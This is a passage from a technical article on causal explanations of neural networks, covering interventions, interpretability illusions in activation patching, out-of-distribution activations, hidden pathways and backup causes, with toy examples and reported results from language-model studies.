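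One reader of the post replied that any explanation can fail on new inputs. If a system agrees with a coarse model on inputs 1 to n, we can always invent another system that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on input n + 1. Every claim about new inputs therefore needs some assumption about how the system behaves beyond the first n. The post's author agrees, but maintains that the coarse model is already a bad explanation on the original inputs, and that the error on (0, 1) only makes this visible.

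Another reader suggested attaching a condition to the coarse model so that it applies only when x₁ = x₂. All its predictions are then correct. People already use many good models this way, relying on them for typical inputs even though they fail on unusual ones. The author accepts this for prediction but not for explanation, because the condition does not identify which input the system uses. Which of them is right depends on what the model is for. Correct predictions are enough for someone monitoring the system under unchanged conditions, but someone who plans to disconnect x₂ needs to know whether the system uses it.

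### What counts as an intervention

All these tests assume that we know when someone has intervened on a given variable. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that some interpretations of "intervention" make a causal model impossible to refute.

Suppose that, according to a model, a barometer's reading causes rain. Someone pushes the needle to "rain", and the sky stays clear. A defender of the model could deny that this refutes it, arguing that an intervention on the reading must leave the relation between reading and rain as it was. Pushing the needle broke that relation, so it wasn't an intervention on the reading, and the model made no prediction about it. The same reply works for every failed experiment, so only actions whose results agree with the model would count as interventions.

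To avoid circular reasoning, we have to decide what counts as an intervention without looking at the outcome. For example, we might agree in advance that an action intervenes on the reading if it touches only the needle. By that criterion, the barometer model is plainly wrong. But someone could dispute the criterion, since an action that appears to touch only one thing may affect others.

Learned alignment maps are nearly circular in the same way. In distributed alignment search, the map determines which change to the activations counts as setting S to 9, and training chooses the map so that this change gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis can still fail if the map must be a rotation, because there may be no rotation that works for all pairs at once, but it cannot fail if the map is unrestricted and the five premises hold. Requiring researchers to test on new names,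 or to fix the map first, prevents some of the outcomes from being used to define the intervention. Beckers and Halpern's rule, which derives the intervention map from the state map, helps only if the researcher has not already fitted the state map to the results.

### When non-uniqueness does harm

Rival models do no harm if they agree about everything the researcher will do with them. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this into a procedure:

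1. List the candidate models that fit the observations.
2. Find an allowed intervention on which at least two of them disagree.
3. Carry it out on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no allowed intervention separates the remaining candidates.

An intervention is allowed only if it stays within a limit, such as a maximum number of variables changed. If the true model was on the list, all the remaining models agree with it on every allowed intervention. Several models may remain, but the researcher can use any of them for these interventions.

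Some tests distinguish between candidate models better than others. Suppose we know which part of an adding network holds its partial sum, but not which two numbers it adds first. Some pairs of inputs can't separate the three possible programs. But with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 9, 8), the output would be 16 if the network adds a + b first, 18 if it adds b + c and 14 if it adds a + c, so one test is enough. If each intervention can only have two outcomes, separating eight groups of candidates takes at least three interventions in the worst case, because each outcome can at best halve the number of groups left.

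Further observations can't replace these tests if the candidates agree on everything that occurs without intervention. Suppose two of them disagree on 40% of the allowed interventions. However much observational data we have, any model we choose will disagree with at least one of the two on at least 20% of the allowed interventions, and it will be wrong about those if that candidate is true.

Khanzadeh and colleagues demonstrate this with images of three handwritten digits whose ink colour depends on their size. A network can do the task using either the digits' shapes or their colours. Networks trained on 60,000 images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from shape-based answers in 26% of cases, as often as colour-based ones did. The two explanations are therefore interchangeable for classifying images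 like those in the training data, but not for images where a digit appears in a different ink. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish which candidate explanations correctly described a network.

The guarantee depends on the list of candidates including a correct model. In some networks, information bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, so none of them was correct. The procedure could still finish normally and certify a wrong model for interventions on that unit. Twenty additional random interventions refuted 69% of these certificates.

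## Interventions that push a system outside its normal states

In the two-neuron adder, the swap that located a + b relied on a neuron that does not affect the output, and it left the network in a state that ordinary inputs might never produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a swap can produce exactly the predicted output through a pathway the network does not normally use.

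### A swap through an unused route

Their example is a small network with one input, x, and three hidden values:

h₁ = x
h₂ = 0
h₃ = x
output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, which reaches it through h₃. Changing h₁ does not affect the output. Changing h₂ would, but h₂ is 0 in every normal run.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is −1. To swap along the direction (1, 1, 0), we change h₁ and h₂ by the same amount until their sum matches the source's. The sum is 1 in the base and −1 in the source, so h₁ and h₂ each fall by 1.

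| What we swap | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The last swap gives the source's output even though h₃ still holds the base's value. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so this direction has an IIA of 100%. Distributed alignment search learns directions from outputs alone, so its objective doesn't favor h₃ over this direction.

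The direction combines a disconnected part, h₁, which differs between inputs but affects nothing, with a dormant part, h₂, which could affect the output but never varies. The swap turns the difference in h₁ into a change in h₂. Parasite features arise in a similar way, but they can also involve directions that are active in normal runs.

### Two cases in language models

An MLP's hidden activations affect the rest of the network only through an output matrix. In GPT-2 small, this matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations are disconnected. To test a direction, Makelov and colleagues remove its disconnected part and repeat the swap.

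They studied sentences in which GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives something. They used distributed alignment search on the MLP in layer 8, and on the residual stream just after it, to find a direction that records whether this person's name comes first or second. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. An earlier analysis had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

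The table shows the percentage of the right name's logit lead over the wrong name that each swap removed. Above 100%, the swap gives the wrong name the higher logit on average, as intended.

| What they swapped | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
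| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the researchers removed its disconnected part. No part of the residual stream is completely disconnected, so there they removed whatever the three attention heads that copy the name do not read, and the direction worked almost as well. They could also find an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

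In a second case, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the larger GPT2-XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again disappeared without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one MLP's output matrix, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, they could closely approximate ROME's edits by changing activations along one direction, and these changes also stopped working without their disconnected part. A successful edit therefore does not show where the model stores a fact.

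### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test can reject even h₃, the direction that obviously carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, swapping along this vector from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ keeps only 20% of its effect.

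That figure depends on the vector's length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length changes the hidden state to (1, 1.6, 1.8), which gives the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but here rescaling removes it. However, (1, 1, 0) then passes the test too, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector on the same line. Without rescaling, (1, 1, 0) keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. The test therefore fails to single out h₃ in this network, with or without rescaling.

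Wu and colleagues also question whether one description of the network is the true one. If we define p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₁ − h₂, the output is

p − q + h₃,

which is x − x + x in normal runs. The swap along (1, 1, 0) changes p, which now looks like a real part of the computation whose contribution q normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network. In language models, they find such cancellation implausible, because it would have to occur in nearly every MLP that lies between two communicating parts.

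The two groups also interpret the language-model results differently. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main pattern, with an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, but they consider 4% a failure to find anything. They point out that a model can lose half its lead when its probability for the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, which doesn't change its answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components with this effect would reliably change the answer. The average lead in their experiment corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and removing 47% of it leaves odds of about 6 to 1, a much larger change than in Wu and colleagues' example.

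The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A trivial high-level model that always returns the source's answer fits such a test perfectly. The experiment with names does not have this problem because its test used new names and sentence templates.

Both groups expect directions like the one in the MLP to be common, but they disagree about what these directions mean. Makelov and colleagues think at least some of them are products of the swap, while Wu and colleagues think they reflect how the network represents information. Makelov and colleagues admit they have no definition of the true explanation that would settle this. They recommend searching the residual stream and checking which components write to and read from any direction found there.

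### How far interventions move activations

Swapping activations between two normal states can produce an abnormal one. Suppose a layer's two activations always lie within the unit circle. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that this can happen for any region except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

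The paper measures the shift with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. Three common techniques, including Boundless DAS, moved activations further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other.

A shift is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if later layers use only an activation's sign, changing the activation from 1 to 3 makes no difference, even if 3 never occurs alongside the other activations. But the shift can matter if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

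In one of the paper's examples, four activations feed three units, and the network answers "class A" if the units' sum is positive. The third unit computes a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄, or zero if that is negative. The natural states are:

| Class | Natural activations | Third unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |

A common way to change the answer from B to A is to add the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit, which no natural input activates, rises to 0.5 and changes the answer to A, while the other two units stay at 0. For the other class B state, the same edit changes the answer through the first unit, which class A inputs also activate.

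Such an edit can also have effects that a test misses. In a version of this network with a third class, C, the edited state gives A in some contexts and C in others, where natural inputs never give C.

### Keeping swaps close to natural states

One remedy penalises unnatural states while training the alignment map. For each swap, the paper's method penalises the distance between the resulting state and the average of natural activations that already have the variable values the swap should produce. On the price task that Wu and colleagues used to introduce Boundless DAS, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering IIA. In a simulated task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 99% in both cases. Maps trained this way also transferred better to new classes. But according to the paper, a smaller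 shift does not rule out an active hidden pathway.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from a model's normal states reveals hidden pathways. To four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, they added pathways that were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers did not change. After each successful intervention, they switched the added pathway off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

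Liu and Chen scored each detection method by how often it rated a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a task about the gender of pronouns, two measures of distance from natural activations scored 0.21 to 0.46, which means that wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine ones. They suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine change often has to be larger.

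After the intervention, their alternative forces each later MLP neuron back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. In the three-unit example, this would return the third unit to 0 and remove the evidence for class A. The method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When the pathway used an unusual combination of 128 neurons, each within its own range, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. First adjusting the activations towards similar natural ones helped in most of these cases, but not on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B.

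Distributed alignment search often found the planted pathways. On the gender task, when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, 81–100% of the successes depended mainly on it. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When the search had to avoid the directions that carry the real signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes on those pathways were still false despite the penalty. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

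Planted pathways do not show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When the search had to avoid one or four of the main directions of variation, about 30% of its successes on a verb-number task looked suspicious. The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because the check caught 80–94% of the planted cases with out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of those with unusual combinations.

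### Backup causes

Interventions can also miss real causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would break the bottle, so it still breaks if only one throw is prevented. A test that prevents one throw at a time would therefore find no cause.

Suppose two neurons, A₁ and A₂, both copy an input x that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

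| Input x | Intervention | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 |
| 1 | Set A₁ to 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Set A₂ to 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Set both to 0 | 0 |
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 0 | Set A₁ to 1 | 1 |

Removing both neurons reveals the redundancy, but a network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs to test. Activating one neuron at a time, on an input where both are normally off, also reveals it and takes far fewer tests. If the output required both neurons to be active, removing one would reveal its role but activating one would not. Mueller therefore recommends testing both activation and removal.

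A backup can also stay inactive until the main cause fails. Suppose A₂ is now 1 only when x is 1 and A₁ is 0. Removing A₁ switches on A₂, so the output stays at 1. Removing A₂ alone has no effect because it is already 0. Single removals therefore miss both causes here, although Mueller writes that they find the main cause and miss the backup. They find the main cause only if the backup is incomplete. For example, if A₂ restored 60% of the output, removing A₁ would still lower it by 40%.

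We can detect a full backup by removing A₁ while holding A₂ at its normal value of 0. This puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself, since one of the two neurons is always on when x is 1. The result is still useful, but it shows what A₁ contributes when the backup cannot respond, not what would happen if A₁ failed.

McGrath and colleagues found backups of this kind in experiments on factual recall, although the backups compensated only partly. Mueller notes that nobody has yet shown fully redundant causes acting at the same time in a large language model. Several components usually contribute to an effect, so removing any one of them measurably changes it.

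### Chains that do not pass on an effect

Even if A affects B and B affects C, A may not affect C. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him and ducks, which saves his life. But he would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

The conclusion fails here because the boulder has two effects on survival, which cancel: it endangers the hiker directly and makes him duck. It can also fail when there is only one path. Suppose A and D are each 0 or 1, and

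B = A + 10D
C = 1 if B is at least 10, and 0 otherwise.

Changing A always changes B by 1, and changing B from 1 to 10 changes C. But A never changes C, because only D can move B past 10.

Mueller gives two conditions that together rule out cases where A affects B and B affects C, but A does not affect C: A can bring B to every value B can take, and every path from A to C goes through B. He expects that single neurons rarely meet both conditions, because many neurons influence B and information can usually travel around it. A researcher who finds the links A → B and B → C should therefore change A and measure C directly before claiming that A affects C.

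The opposite mistake is to discard A because it has no effect on the final answer. IIA usually compares only final outputs, so confirming the link from A to B in these examples requires measuring B as well.

Mueller traced the causes of an intermediate feature in Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. The feature is in the fourth attention layer and promotes the next item in a sequence. An earlier causal diagram included it but showed no causes for it, because the method kept only features that affected the final answer. When Mueller used the feature's activation as the outcome, the new diagram showed a chain from features for particular numbers to features for number sequences, and then to features for increasing sequences. It also included features that respond to citations, which may reflect the sample of texts more than how the model continues a list.
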